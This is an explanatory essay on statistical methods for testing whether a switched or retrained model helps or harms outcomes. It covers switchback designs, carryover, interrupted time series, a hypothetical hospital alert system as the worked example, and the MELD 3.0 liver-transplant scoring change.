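The data can help to choose m, but this can take many periods. Bojinov and colleagues propose running the experiment on two separate stretches of time, one designed for a shorter carryover and the other for a longer one. If the shorter value is long enough, the two estimates should differ only by chance. In one simulated example with a true m of 2, they tried to rule out an m of 1. The p-value was 0.18 with 210 periods and 0.16 with 1,020, and it fell below 0.05 only with 2,010.

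Liu and Zhong instead test whether assignments from more than m periods ago still affect the outcome. They start with the shortest m and stop at the first value that the test does not reject. The rejected values give a lower limit on how long carryover lasts. The value they stop at could still be too short, because a small experiment may miss weak carryover. A hospital therefore has to rely mostly on what it knows about the causes of carryover, such as how long the response team takes to clear a backlog.

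Carryover also complicates the randomization test. The usual test checks whether the choice of model ever makes a difference, including just after a switch. If switching confuses staff for a day, the test can detect an effect even though the two models would perform equally well in continuous use. Liu and Zhong's test avoids this. Before the draw, the operator groups neighboring blocks into sections longer than m periods. After the draw, the operator keeps the sections in which one model ran throughout, drops the first m periods of each, and reassigns only whole sections.

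The loss from carryover depends on the length of the blocks. With 20 weekly blocks and two days of carryover, each block can be its own section, so the hospital loses two days in seven and still has over a million possible reassignments. If the 20 blocks are only as long as the carryover, the hospital must pair them into ten sections, and on average five of these will have the same version throughout. Five sections allow 32 reassignments, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03.

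### A hundred times the carryover

Bojinov and colleagues suggest making the experiment more than 100 times as long as the assumed carryover. At exactly 100 times, their schedule has 98 coin flips. About half of these leave the version unchanged, so the system changes version about 48 times.

| Carryover | Length of the test | Average time between changes |
|---|---|---|
| One day | More than 100 days | About two days |
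| One week | About two years | About two weeks |
| One month | More than eight years | About two months |

The advice comes at the end of their simulations on estimating the carryover itself. For choosing a test's length in general, they recommend a power calculation. But 100 times the carryover is not excessive for estimating an effect either. In the simulation with the correct m, the test lasted 60 times the carryover, and the standard deviation of the estimate was 2.8 for a true effect of 3.

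In the invented hospital, the length of the test depends on which effect the managers care about. A backlog of alerts might clear within a day, so they could learn in three or four months how the candidate affects the response team's workload. Nurses' trust in the alerts may take a month or more to adjust, so testing that effect would take eight years. The hospital would have replaced the candidate with retrained versions several times before the test ended.

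### Daily cycles and slow drifts

Some companies alternate the versions at fixed intervals instead of randomizing the schedule. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (Hu, 2026) shows how this can fail. If a ride-hailing company alternates every hour, the same version runs from 8 to 9 every morning, and the effect of rush hour looks like an effect of that version. A hospital that alternated every 12 hours would run one version every day and the other every night.

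Independent coin flips prevent such a fixed pattern, but chance can still give one version more of the busy hours. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) shows that balancing the daily and weekly cycles between the two versions reduces the variance.

Autocorrelation favors more frequent switching. Suppose a staff shortage in the invented hospital adds 5 minutes to every wait for two weeks. If the hospital switches every day or two, both versions will probably run for part of the shortage. If it switches every month, one version may run for the whole shortage and look worse because of it. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* concludes more generally that switching less often reduces the bias from carryover but increases the variance from correlated outcomes. Xiong and colleagues' estimator has this bias because it uses every period, including those just after a change. Bojinov and colleagues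 avoid it by discarding those periods, which leaves a smaller sample.

So no single switching frequency is best for every system. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* compares schedules under a range of more advanced estimators and finds that, for all of them, the best schedule depends on the size of the carryover effect and on the autocorrelation. The invented hospital could measure the autocorrelation of its waits from past records before the test, but not the carryover, because the candidate has never run.

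Other changes can also coincide with the schedule. If the hospital tries out a new staffing plan that starts every other Monday, and the alert versions also change on Mondays, the two effects may be hard to separate. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* recommends randomizing when the intervals start and end. Its full method, which also uses data from before the experiment, reduced the mean squared error by 33% compared with a ride-sharing platform's existing design. (Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth.)

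Hu randomizes the length of each run. At each change, the operator draws a run length from a distribution that mostly gives long runs. If the run would end within the carryover time, the operator uses that length. Otherwise, the version runs through the carryover time, and the operator then draws the remaining length from a distribution that mostly gives short runs. Many runs therefore last just long enough to yield some clean data. In long tests, this design reduces the worst-case mean squared error by at least 32% compared with independent flips at fixed intervals. If the error is inversely proportional to the length of the test, the hospital could get the same precision in about 68 weeks instead of 100. But the version could change at any hour, including the middle of a night shift.

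### Throwing out unbalanced schedules

If coin flips set the schedule, one version may get most of the weekends. The organization can avoid this by *rerandomizing*, which means drawing random schedules until one meets a standard of balance it set beforehand.

Zeng, Adjaho and colleagues (2026), in *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments*, repeat this every period, using the latest outcomes to divide many regions into two similar groups. This reduces the error when past outcomes predict future ones, but it needs many regions. Missault and colleagues balance their schedules so that a fixed share of products gets the new treatment in each period and every product gets it equally often. Both methods need separate units, which a hospital whose wards share one response team does not have.

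For a single system, Zeng and colleagues point to a 2025 method by Ni and others for choosing the whole schedule in advance. The method can balance only what the organization already knows about every period. The invented hospital could give each version a similar number of weekends, holidays and winter weeks, but it could not balance an unforeseen outbreak.

### Stopping early

A hospital should not have to wait 100 days to find out that the candidate is doing serious harm. But checking the results every day with an ordinary test would raise the false-alarm rate. In *Anytime-valid inference in N-of-1 trials*, Malenica, Guo and colleagues (2023) simulated one-patient trials with no treatment effect and repeated a standard test after every block. The false-alarm rate reached about 60% after six blocks.

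Ham and colleagues provide an anytime-valid interval for a single system that flips a coin in every period. For each period, the analyst subtracts the forecast from the outcome, then multiplies the result by 2 if the candidate ran or by −2 if the incumbent ran. The average of these values estimates the effect. The sum of their squares is S. After t periods, the interval is

average ± (1/t) × √[ (Sη² + 1)/η² × ln((Sη² + 1)/α²) ],

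where ln is the natural logarithm, α is the accepted false-alarm rate and η is a constant, chosen in advance, that determines when the interval is narrowest relative to an ordinary one. The analyst can check it after every period. If the outcome is waiting time and the whole interval lies above zero, there is evidence that the candidate makes waits longer.

Suppose the invented hospital flips a coin daily and its forecasts are off by about 4 minutes. Each squared value is about 64, so S is 6,400 after 100 days. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.035, the interval is the estimate plus or minus 2.4 minutes. An ordinary interval, valid for one planned look at the data, would be plus or minus 1.6 minutes.

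Good forecasts matter much more than that difference. If the hospital used the raw waits of about 35 minutes, S would be 490,000 and the interval would be plus or minus 21 minutes, even with the best choice of η. In one of Ham and colleagues' simulations, with 20 units, accurate forecasts reduced the average time to a verdict from 36 periods to 5.5. Forecasts from a badly chosen model reduced it only from 34 to 29.

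The interval is only approximately valid at first, so Ham and colleagues advise against looking before the fifth period. They also compared three ways of analyzing a simulated experiment with two units, no carryover and at most 190 periods:

| Method | Average stopping time | Width at period 190 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look at the end | 190 periods | 5.61 | 90% |
| Five planned looks | 74 periods | 7.36 | 88% |
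| A look after every period | 70 periods | 11.56 | 79% |

Allowing looks at any time doubled the interval's width and reduced power by 11 percentage points, though the experiment usually ended much earlier. Five planned looks saved nearly as much time with little loss of power. Planned looks are probably the better choice if a hospital committee meets only on fixed dates. However, the hospital cannot respond between planned looks or extend the test after the last one.

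Continuous checking is most useful for catching large harms. Ham and colleagues reanalyzed a Netflix test of a new sign-up page that had a fault in the Firefox browser. The test exposed about 30,000 visitors over two weeks, and the estimated loss of sign-ups was about 20 percentage points. Their interval would have revealed the harm before the 70th visitor. But Netflix could assign each visitor separately, whereas a hospital with one coin flip a day needs 70 days to make 70 assignments.

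A more serious limitation for anyone choosing a permanent version is that Ham and colleagues' interval covers only the effect of running the candidate in the current period, given whatever ran before. If harm builds up over a week, switching versions daily can miss most of it. The hospital could then draw the wrong conclusion about continuous use, even if the interval is correct for the immediate effect.

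Randomizing whole blocks, as Malenica and colleagues do, offers a way around this. Their method allows any summary of a block's outcomes, so the hospital can use only the outcomes from after the carryover has faded. With a week of carryover, it could run two-week blocks and count the second week of each. If the carryover does end within a week, each block then shows what continuous use would look like. The drawback is the time this takes, since simulated trials with a clear effect and no carryover stopped after about 32 blocks on average, which would be 64 weeks here.

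### When the switching is itself a hazard

A passenger does not need to know which pricing algorithm a ride-hailing company is running, but a nurse may need to know which alert model is running, because the same score can mean a different risk under each version. The problem can be worse for a plant operator, because the right way to take over by hand may depend on the controller's objective.

Before planning a switchback, the organization should ask whether staff could work safely without knowing which version is running. If the screens, the meaning of the scores and the correct responses are the same in both versions, they could, and frequent switching adds little risk for them. Otherwise, the screen has to show the version clearly and staff have to practice with both. Each of the about 48 changes would then be an occasion for someone to follow the previous version's rules, so a reversal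 design with a few long phases is safer.

Each change can also fail for technical reasons. If one change in 500 fails, a schedule with 48 changes has about a 9% chance of at least one failure. In a plant, the incoming controller starts from the pressures and temperatures that the outgoing one left, so engineers may need to wait for a steady state before each change.

That wait can bias the comparison. If engineers postpone changes whenever the plant is unstable, the extra unstable hours all go to the version already running. It is better to restrict the draw in advance to times that are normally safe, such as shift changes in a hospital. If someone still has to postpone a change, the analyst should assign each hour to a version according to the schedule the coin produced, even though some hours then count towards a version that was not running. This makes the two versions look more alike,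 but it keeps the randomization test valid.

Staff also should not know the schedule too far ahead. Liu and Zhong note that riders may turn down a trip if they know a lower fare is coming. Similarly, staff who expect the old alerts back tomorrow might put off a task until then. Liu and Zhong provide a test for such anticipation, but preventing it is simpler. The hospital can show staff the current version without announcing the next one, while a duty engineer holds the full schedule and has the authority to stop it.

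Some confusion will last for the whole experiment. Nurses who never know how long a version will stay may distrust both versions, or respond to every alert with the same caution. Dropping the first m periods after each change does not remove this lasting effect, which could hide a harm that appears only once staff rely on the candidate.

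## When the system can be switched only once

An organization that cannot go back to the old version cannot use a reversal design. It has only a single series of measurements, with one switch partway through. It can still do better than compare the average before the switch with the average after, because the earlier measurements show where the outcome was heading. This design is an *interrupted time series*. Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, call it arguably the "next best" approach.

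### Extending the old trend

The analyst fits a line to the outcome before the switch and extends it past the switch, as an estimate of what would have happened without the update. The effect is the gap between that line and the later results. The usual model is

Y = b0 + b1 × time + b2 × after + b3 × (time since the switch) × after + error,

where Y is the outcome in a given week, and "after" is 0 before the switch and 1 from then on. The coefficients have these meanings:

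- b0 is the level at the start of the series.
- b1 is the weekly trend before the switch.
- b2 is the immediate jump at the switch.
- b3 is the change in the weekly trend after the switch.

So the estimated effect k weeks after the switch is b2 + b3 × k.

Suppose the invented hospital updates its alerts at week 40, and the fitted values for the average wait are b0 = 36 minutes, b1 = 0.1, b2 = −3 and b3 = 0.2. The old trend predicts a wait of 40 minutes at week 40, and the update cuts it to 37. Ten weeks later, the old trend predicts 41 minutes and the fitted line gives 40, so the gain has shrunk to 1 minute. After 15 weeks, the gain is gone. A hospital that reported only b2 would report the initial 3-minute improvement but not its disappearance.

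The last term must contain the time since the switch, not the time since the start of the series. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) printed the second form, which their *Corrigendum* (2020) corrected. Both forms fit the same lines, but in the second form b2 is the gap between the two lines at week 0. In the example that gap is −3 − 0.2 × 40 = −11 minutes, an improvement no patient experienced, because week 0 came before the switch.

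The hospital must also decide what shape of effect to look for. An update might change the level, the trend or both, and it might act at once, after a delay or only for a while. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise choosing the shape before seeing the results, because an analyst who tries several and keeps the best fit will often mistake random variation for an effect.

### Why the intervals come out too narrow

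Ordinary regression treats each week's error as unrelated to the last. With autocorrelation, the error in each week is

ρ × (last week's error) + new noise,

where ρ is the autocorrelation (in this section only; earlier it stood for the rate of disagreement). The estimates of b2 and b3 are still right on average, but the series holds less information than its length suggests. For a simple average over a long series, n measurements are worth about n × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, 48 weeks count as 32. If ρ is 0.6, they count as 12, and an honest interval is twice as wide as the naive one.

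Both values are realistic. *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series studies* (Turner, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) found a median autocorrelation of 0.2 in a collection of published interrupted time series, and a quarter of the series had 0.6 or more. The study then simulated 10,000 datasets for each of 800 combinations of effect, series length and autocorrelation. Most methods produced 95% intervals that contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. Methods that correct for autocorrelation helped only partly, because they underestimated it, especially in short series.

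The hospital also cannot safely test for autocorrelation first and correct only if it finds some. With 48 measurements and a true ρ of 0.2, the most common test detected the autocorrelation in 7% of simulations, wrongly indicated none in 63%, and was inconclusive in the rest.

The choice of statistical method can determine whether a change appears significant. Turner and colleagues reanalyzed a hospital's switch to cleaning rooms with bleach, using 10 monthly infection rates from before the switch and 24 from after. Six methods gave similar estimates of the immediate drop, but their p-values ranged from 0.002 to 0.095. For series of 12 or more points, the researchers prefer restricted maximum likelihood, which underestimates autocorrelation the least. The hospital should specify its method in advance so that it isn't tempted to choose one based on the p-values.

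### What else can look like an effect

A correct interval accounts only for random variation, not for anything else that changed around the time of the switch. According to Kratochwill and colleagues, such events are typically the most important threat to any time series.

Seasonal changes are the easiest to foresee. The analyst can allow for them by adding a term for each calendar month, but needs at least two years of earlier data to tell a seasonal pattern from a trend.

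Other changes often happen in the same week as a model update, partly because organizations bundle them. A hospital may introduce new alerts together with a new staff rota, since both require training. A regression cannot separate the effects of two changes that start on the same day and influence the same outcome.

A change in record-keeping can also look like an effect of the update. Suppose the old system started the clock when a patient's blood pressure fell, and the new one starts it when the alert appears on a nurse's screen. The recorded wait would shorten even though nobody reached a patient sooner. A gradual change is less of a problem because it becomes part of the earlier trend. In their worked example, Lopez Bernal and colleagues estimate that heart admissions fell by 11% after Italy banned smoking in public places in January 2005. Italian hospitals had been gradually adopting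 a new blood test for heart damage since 2000. If they had all adopted it in January 2005 instead, the test could have hidden or exaggerated the fall.

Finally, the mix of patients may change. If a neighboring hospital opens a cancer unit and takes some of the sickest patients, deaths will fall whichever alert system is in use.

### Retraining after a bad stretch

Organizations often retrain a model because results have been poor. A bad stretch is usually partly bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat, so results tend to improve afterwards even if the update does nothing. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

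Suppose the invented hospital's true rate stays at 30 serious events a week, or 120 in every four-week period. Chance alone typically moves the four-week total by about 11 (the square root of 120) in either direction. In an ordinary year, the worst of the 13 periods will have about 138 events. If managers retrain the model after that period and the new version is exactly as good as the old one, they should expect 120 events in the next period. The update will then appear to have prevented 18 events, a fall of 13%.

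The recovery is slower when neighboring periods resemble each other. If the correlation between one period and the next is 0.5, about half of the excess remains in the next period and a quarter in the one after. Managers could easily mistake this slow recovery for staff gradually learning to use the new alerts.

Fitting a trend can make the error worse. Suppose the hospital had exactly 120 events in each of the first 12 periods and 138 in the last. A line fitted to those 13 points rises by about 0.6 events per period and predicts an average of 129 per period over the following year. If the hospital actually has 120 events per period that year, the estimate from the trend would be that the update prevented about 118 events. Comparing the two yearly averages would give an estimate of 18.

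A hospital can avoid the problem by retraining on a fixed calendar. If a bad stretch prompted the retraining, the analyst should leave that stretch out of the baseline and use the incumbent's results from the weeks or months spent building and checking the candidate. Nobody selected those results for being bad, so they make a much fairer baseline, provided the hospital sets the switch date without looking at them.

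### Strengthening the comparison

Most defences against these problems need preparation before the switch. The simplest is a long baseline, which shows the seasons, the trend and the usual size of the noise. Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length Relationship*, found that only larger effects could be detected when the series was short or the switch came well before or after its midpoint. But more history isn't always better. If the hospital reorganized its wards three years ago, earlier measurements describe a different trend. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend plotting the data to look for such breaks.

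A *comparison series* tracks the outcome at a place that the update cannot affect but that is exposed to the same outside events, such as a nearby hospital still using the old version. Subtracting its change from the updated hospital's change gives a *difference-in-differences* estimate. For example, if the average wait falls from 40 minutes to 36 at the updated hospital and from 38 to 36 at the nearby one, the estimate is −4 − (−2) = −2 minutes.

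This calculation assumes that without the update the two hospitals would have changed by the same amount, so they should at least have moved together in the past. Subtracting a second series also adds that series' noise. If both are equally noisy, the difference is steadier than the original only when the correlation between them exceeds 0.5. The comparison also doesn't correct for regression to the mean, because the neighboring hospital did not have the bad stretch and so would not show the same rebound.

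When no single neighbor matches well, the analyst can build a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of several comparison series with weights chosen to reproduce the hospital's past. Suppose the invented hospital's waits in three quarters before the switch were 40, 42 and 38 minutes. Hospital A's waits were 36, 40 and 32 minutes, and hospital B's were 44 in all three quarters. Giving each a weight of one half reproduces the invented hospital's waits. If A and B then record 34 and 42 minutes after the switch, the synthetic control's wait is 38 minutes. If the invented hospital records 36, the estimated reduction is 2 minutes. Three quarters are far too few in practice, because with enough candidate hospitals some set of weights will match a short history by chance.

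*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) used a related method to evaluate a new sepsis alert introduced in both emergency departments of a San Diego health system. The study covered 6,217 patients over 705 days before the alert and 145 days after. A statistical model predicted deaths from past data, allowing for how ill patients were, the season and longer trends. The hospital death rate among patients with sepsis fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. The model predicted that it would have risen to 11.4% without the alert, so the estimated benefit was 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives.

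More than half of that benefit comes from the predicted rise, which nobody could observe. The prediction may be right, since the 145 days ran through the winter, but a department without the alert would have helped to check it. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such department, because both started using the alert at the same time. The fall in deaths was statistically significant in only one of them.

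*Sham switch dates* test the method. Using only data from before the real switch, the analyst pretends that the update happened on earlier dates and repeats the whole analysis for each. The estimated effects should all be close to zero. If 20 sham dates give jumps of up to 4 minutes in either direction, a real jump of 3 minutes is unremarkable, whatever its p-value. Neighboring sham dates share most of their data, so 20 of them provide less evidence than 20 independent checks.

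The hospital can also track a second outcome that the update should not change, such as how long patients with suspected fractures wait for an X-ray. A staff shortage would lengthen that wait too. If X-ray waits also shorten after the switch, better staffing is a more likely explanation than a better model. How quickly the response team answers telephone calls would be a poor choice, because the number of alerts affects how busy the team is.

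The last defence is to keep the old model running in the background, where it scores patients but raises no alerts. This reverses the earlier shadow run and gives the hospital one fixed yardstick for how ill its patients are. Suppose that before the switch the old model rated 200 of the 1,000 weekly admissions as high-risk. Of these, 11% had a serious event, compared with 1% of the other 800, which makes 30 events a week. After the switch it rates only 150 patients as high-risk:

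| | High-risk patients | Other patients | Expected events at the old rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 200 | 800 | 22 + 8 = 30 |
| After the switch | 150 | 850 | 16.5 + 8.5 = 25 |

Events would fall by a sixth even though neither group of patients did better. The analyst can use the old scores to compare patients of similar risk before and after the switch.

The scores have to come from the time of admission, because later scores depend on treatment and the new alerts change who gets treated. If the vendor will not let the hospital run the old model even silently, the hospital can use a simple published severity score instead, as long as it calculates the score the same way throughout.

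### Drawing the switch date at random

A hospital that can switch only once may still be able to choose the date. If it picks the date at random, it can use the same randomization test as for a reversal design, with possible dates in place of possible schedules.

Saul and Norbury (2021), in *A Randomized Case Series Approach to Testing Efficacy of Interventions*, show how this works with a speech-training app for autistic children who speak few or no words. They measured each child's speech on 17 occasions, and training could start at any occasion from the fifth to the twelfth. For each possible start, they subtracted the average score before it from the average after it. With eight possible starts, the smallest p-value for one child could be 1/8, or 0.125. In their example, the difference for the real start ranked fifth, which gives a p-value of 5/8.

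A hospital needs at least 20 possible switch dates to reach a p-value of 0.05. If it draws the date from 20 consecutive Mondays and allows at least 12 weeks before the switch and 12 after, the test takes 43 weeks. A hospital with a vendor's deadline can still run the test if it starts early enough to fit all 20 dates before the deadline.

The random date protects against coincidences, because nobody could have timed the switch to match a new rota or the end of influenza season. It also guards against mistaking recovery from a bad stretch for an effect of the update, since results would return to normal at the same time whichever date the hospital drew. The p-value stays valid with any trend or season, although a strong trend can make a real effect harder to detect.

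The test has low power. With exactly 20 dates, the p-value can reach 0.05 only if the real date shows a larger effect than every other date, including the Monday after it, which classifies only one week differently. If the phases are about equally long, that later date shows the larger effect whenever the wait in the first week of the new version is closer to the old average than to the new one. A bad first week, or nurses who need a week to get used to the new alerts, would be enough to raise the p-value to 0.10.

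The hospital can relax this by measuring every day and allowing the switch on any day in the same 19-week span. That gives 134 possible dates, and the real one can rank as low as sixth and still have a p-value below 0.05. But engineers and trainers have to be ready on all 134. Tanious and Onghena also recommend repeating the experiment on other subjects. If a second hospital with the same vendor draws its own date, and each hospital draws from eight dates, there are 64 possible combinations, so the combined p-value could be as low as 1/64.

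### A national switch in how patients are ranked for liver transplants

On 13 July 2023 the United States changed the formula that ranks patients waiting for a liver. The formula, called MELD, uses blood tests to estimate how likely a patient is to die soon. The previous version underestimated the risk for women, who were less likely than men to get a transplant. The new version, MELD 3.0, has refitted coefficients, includes another blood test, and gives women 1.33 extra points. All hospitals had to change together because their patients compete for the same livers and must be ranked by the same score.

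Several groups have compared women's results before and after the change, with men as the comparison series. *Liver Transplant Rates Have Equalized between Males and Females with MELD 3.0* (Kwong, Schladt and colleagues, 2024) used six months on each side. UPMC (2025), a hospital system in Pittsburgh, used a year on each side, as did a study that the American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases (AASLD) announced in *Updated Model Reduces Liver Transplant Disparities for Women* (2024). *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues, 2026) compared survival among 27,082 patients who joined the waiting list before or after the change. The last column is the women's change minus the men's, calculated from these sources' figures.

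| Source and outcome | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwong and colleagues: transplants per 100 person-years | 93 → 106 | 104 → 101 | +16 |
| UPMC: transplant within 90 days | 46.0% → 50.6% | 51.7% → 53.8% | +2.5 points |
| AASLD: died or became too sick within 90 days | 14.4% → 9.1% | 9.9% → 7.7% | −3.1 points |
| Di Napoli and colleagues: survived 180 days | 92.94% → 92.26% | 93.89% → 92.77% | +0.44 points |

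The results for men show why a comparison series matters. In the AASLD study, the share of women who died or became too sick for a transplant fell by 5.3 points, but the share of men also fell, by 2.2 points. Kwong, who led the study and had helped develop the new score, attributes part of the improvement to technology that made more livers available.

Men are an imperfect comparison group, though, because a liver that goes to a woman cannot go to a man. The figure of 16 in the first row includes the men's loss of 3. It correctly measures how much the gap between the sexes narrowed, but it probably overstates how much women gained.

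*Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0* (Tanaka, Shane and Lai, 2025) estimates how the effect of the switch changed over time, using daily records of 60,159 candidates from February 2020 to September 2024. Before the switch, women's odds of a transplant were 0.86 times men's. At the switch, that ratio rose by a factor of 1.36 (95% interval 1.16 to 1.60). Three months later the factor was 1.18, which brings women roughly level with men (0.86 × 1.18 ≈ 1.01). By the end of the study the estimated factor was 0.81, which would mean that women's odds relative to men's were lower than before the switch.

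The early gain is convincing because it was large, came at the expected time and favored the group the new formula was meant to help. The later reversal is less certain, because an estimate at the far end of a fitted trend depends heavily on the shape the analyst chose for the trend. The one-year comparisons cannot show whether the reversal happened, since an average over the year could hide a good start followed by a decline.

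Cafarella writes in *Improving Liver Allocation*, a briefing for the board that approved the new score, that the same package also revised the score for children and the criteria for the most urgent patients. The national registry also replaced its "Gender" field with "Birth sex", which could have moved patients between the two groups being compared. This probably mattered little, because Duong, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in a *Reply* on the validation of MELD 3.0, found that birth sex differed from the sex used for the score in only 96 of 28,479 new registrations.

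Di Napoli and colleagues conclude that MELD 3.0 failed, because women on the waiting list still had worse survival than men and survival had fallen for both. But in their figures the survival gap narrowed from 0.95 points to 0.51. The standard error of that change, calculated from their standard errors, is about 0.8 points, so the data are consistent with a modest improvement, no change or a modest deterioration.

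Their two groups are also hard to compare. They say each covers 443 days of new patients, but their dates span 324 days before the switch and 417 after. More than half of the earlier period falls within 180 days of the switch, so patients who joined the list then could spend part of their 180-day follow-up under the new score. That would make the two versions look more alike. Ending the earlier group's follow-up on the day of the switch would have prevented this.

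## How long a test must run and which harms it can miss

Di Napoli and colleagues followed 27,082 patients and still could not tell whether the new liver score had narrowed the survival gap between women and men. An organization can work out before it switches models whether its own test is likely to be inconclusive too. A test for a rare outcome would often take years, and an organization that learns this before the switch still has time to change the outcome it measures, the schedule or the tolerance.

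### The calculation before the switch

According to Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, the calculation needs four numbers: the false-alarm rate, the power, the smallest difference that matters, and the variability of the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, the variability follows from the rates themselves. If p₁ and p₂ are the event rates under the two versions and p̄ is their average, the number of patients per version is

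n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided false-alarm rate of 5%, and the 0.84 to 80% power. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* gives the example of repeat surgery after ankle fractures, where 5% of one group and 10% of the other need a second operation. The formula gives a sample size of 433 patients per group.

The invented hospital has rarer events and is looking for smaller differences. Serious adverse events follow 3% of its 1,000 weekly admissions:

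| Event rate with the candidate | Patients per version | Weeks on each version | Extra events while the candidate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5,300 | 5 | 53 |
| 3.6% | 13,900 | 14 | 83 |
| 3.3% | 53,200 | 53 | 160 |
| 3.15% | 208,000 | 208 | 312 |

To detect a rise from 3% to 3.3%, the hospital needs a year on each version. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the time, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The last column shows that, as with small steps, the smaller the harm, the more patients suffer before it shows up in the averages.

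If the hospital cannot spare two years, it can calculate the power of the longest test it can run, as Hickey and colleagues suggest. With 13 weeks on each version, the power to detect a rise to 3.3% is about 28%, so the test would miss the harm about seven times out of ten. The hospital could also accept more false alarms. If it tests only for harm, at a 10% false-alarm rate, it needs about 31,000 patients per version instead of 53,000. This is reasonable when it is easy to go back to the incumbent.

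### What autocorrelation adds

The formula treats every admission as independent, so the hospital has to correct it for autocorrelation. Let σ² be the variance of one week's result and ρ the correlation between one week and the next. In a first-order process, the correlation is ρ after one week, ρ² after two, and so on. The average of n consecutive weeks then has a variance of

(σ²/n) × [1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/n) × ρᵏ],

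where the sum runs over every gap k from one week to n − 1 weeks. *On the variability and dependence of human leg stiffness across strides* gives the general form of this expression, for any pattern of correlation. The part in square brackets is the *variance inflation*. As the phase gets longer, it approaches

(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ),

a ratio that Lambert, Lei and colleagues (2023) derive in *Autocorrelated measurement processes and inference for ordinary differential equation models*. They became interested in the problem when a model of an electrochemistry experiment gave them unrealistically precise estimates.

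If ρ is 0.3, the inflation is 1.3/0.7, or 1.86. The hospital would then need 99 weeks on each version, almost four years in all.

Switching more often can reduce this, because a staff shortage then affects both versions and largely cancels when the hospital subtracts one average from the other. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* expresses this algebraically. When each version runs for many periods in a row, the error of the estimate depends on the variance of e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + …, where each e is one period's noise. With strict alternation, it depends on the variance of e₁ − e₂ + e₃ − …, in which neighboring errors offset each other.

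For a correlation of 0.3 and no carryover, the invented hospital would need:

| Schedule | Variance inflation | Weeks on each version to detect 3.3% |
|---|---|---|
| One long phase per version | 1.86 | 99 |
| Coin flip every four weeks | 1.55 | 83 |
| Coin flip every week | 1.00 | 53 |
| Both versions in every two weeks, in random order | 0.70 | 37 |
| Strict weekly alternation | 0.54 | 29 |

Randomizing the order of the two versions within each pair of weeks is usually better than strictly alternating them. It is somewhat less precise, but it prevents the schedule from matching a fortnightly staff rota, as strict alternation can.

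The numbers of weeks in the table are proportional to the variance of the weekly count, which the hospital should measure from its own records. Chance alone gives the weekly count a standard deviation of 5.4 events. If outbreaks and staffing raise the standard deviation to 7, the variance is 1.7 times as large, and so is every number of weeks in the table.

### When carryover rules out fast switching

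Alternating quickly between versions works only if each version's effects end quickly. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) addresses carryover by discarding observations made within a set time after each switch. If effects last a week, a hospital that alternates weekly would have to discard all its data.

The hospital could instead run four-week blocks in random order and drop the first week of each. The three remaining weeks have an inflation of 1.46, and using only three of every four weeks raises the total inflation to 1.46 × 4/3 = 1.95. The test would then need about 104 weeks on each version, slightly more than with one long phase each. The blocks protect much better against coincidences, but they no longer save time. Following the advice to run a switchback for 100 times its carryover would give only 100 weeks in total, less than half the time needed to detect this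 harm.

A hospital that ignores carryover to save time may get the direction of the effect wrong. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* estimated how the effects of past experiments on a ride-sharing platform built up over time. In 68% of cases, the effect changed sign depending on how long the treatment had been running. For example, higher prices can deter riders immediately and attract more drivers later.

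The simulations in *Unraveling the Interplay* show the trade-off using data from a ride-sharing company. Frequent switching gave the most precise estimates when the new policy had no effect or raised income by 2%. When the effect was 15% and the carryover was correspondingly larger, switching once a day was better. The paper therefore recommends judging the carryover first and considering the autocorrelation only if the carryover is weak.

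### Power when there are only a few switches

The formulas above suit designs with many switches. Simulation is more reliable for designs with few. The analyst generates thousands of artificial series that resemble the hospital's past records, adds an effect of known size, applies the planned analysis to each, and counts how often it finds the effect. Beard, Brown and Shahab (2025), in *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research*, provide free software that does this for a single switch. They warn against the common rule of 50 to 100 measurements, which ignores the size of the effect and the noise.

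In Linden's simulations, with an autocorrelation of 0.5 and the switch at the midpoint, a series of 20 measurements had 80% power to detect a sudden jump only if the jump was at least three times the standard deviation of the noise. With 50 measurements, the jump still had to be at least 2.5 standard deviations. In the invented hospital, three standard deviations are about 16 events a week, so a 20-week series could reliably detect a rise from 30 events a week to 46, but not a much smaller one.

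Planners who calculate how long a test must run often end up with long studies. *The development, implementation and evaluation of clinical pathways* describes a plan to evaluate new care for chronic lung disease in Saskatchewan. The team ran simulations based on two years of readmission records and decided on three years of monthly data before the change and three years after it.

Staggering the update across several parts of a system helps if there are enough parts. In *Power of a randomization test in a single case multiple baseline*, Bouwmeester and Jongerling (2020) simulated studies in which each participant starts treatment at a randomly chosen moment. They varied the number of participants (2 to 12), the possible starting moments for each (2 to 4), the measurements per participant (15 to 60) and the effect size (0.3, 0.6 or 1 standard deviation). For every combination, they generated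 500 datasets, applied a randomization test at the 5% level, and repeated the procedure 100 times.

Averaged over the other settings and without autocorrelation, the power was as follows:

- For an effect of 1 standard deviation, six participants gave 80% power.
- For an effect of 0.6, the number was eight in their results and ten in their discussion.
- For an effect of 0.3, even 12 participants gave less than 50%.

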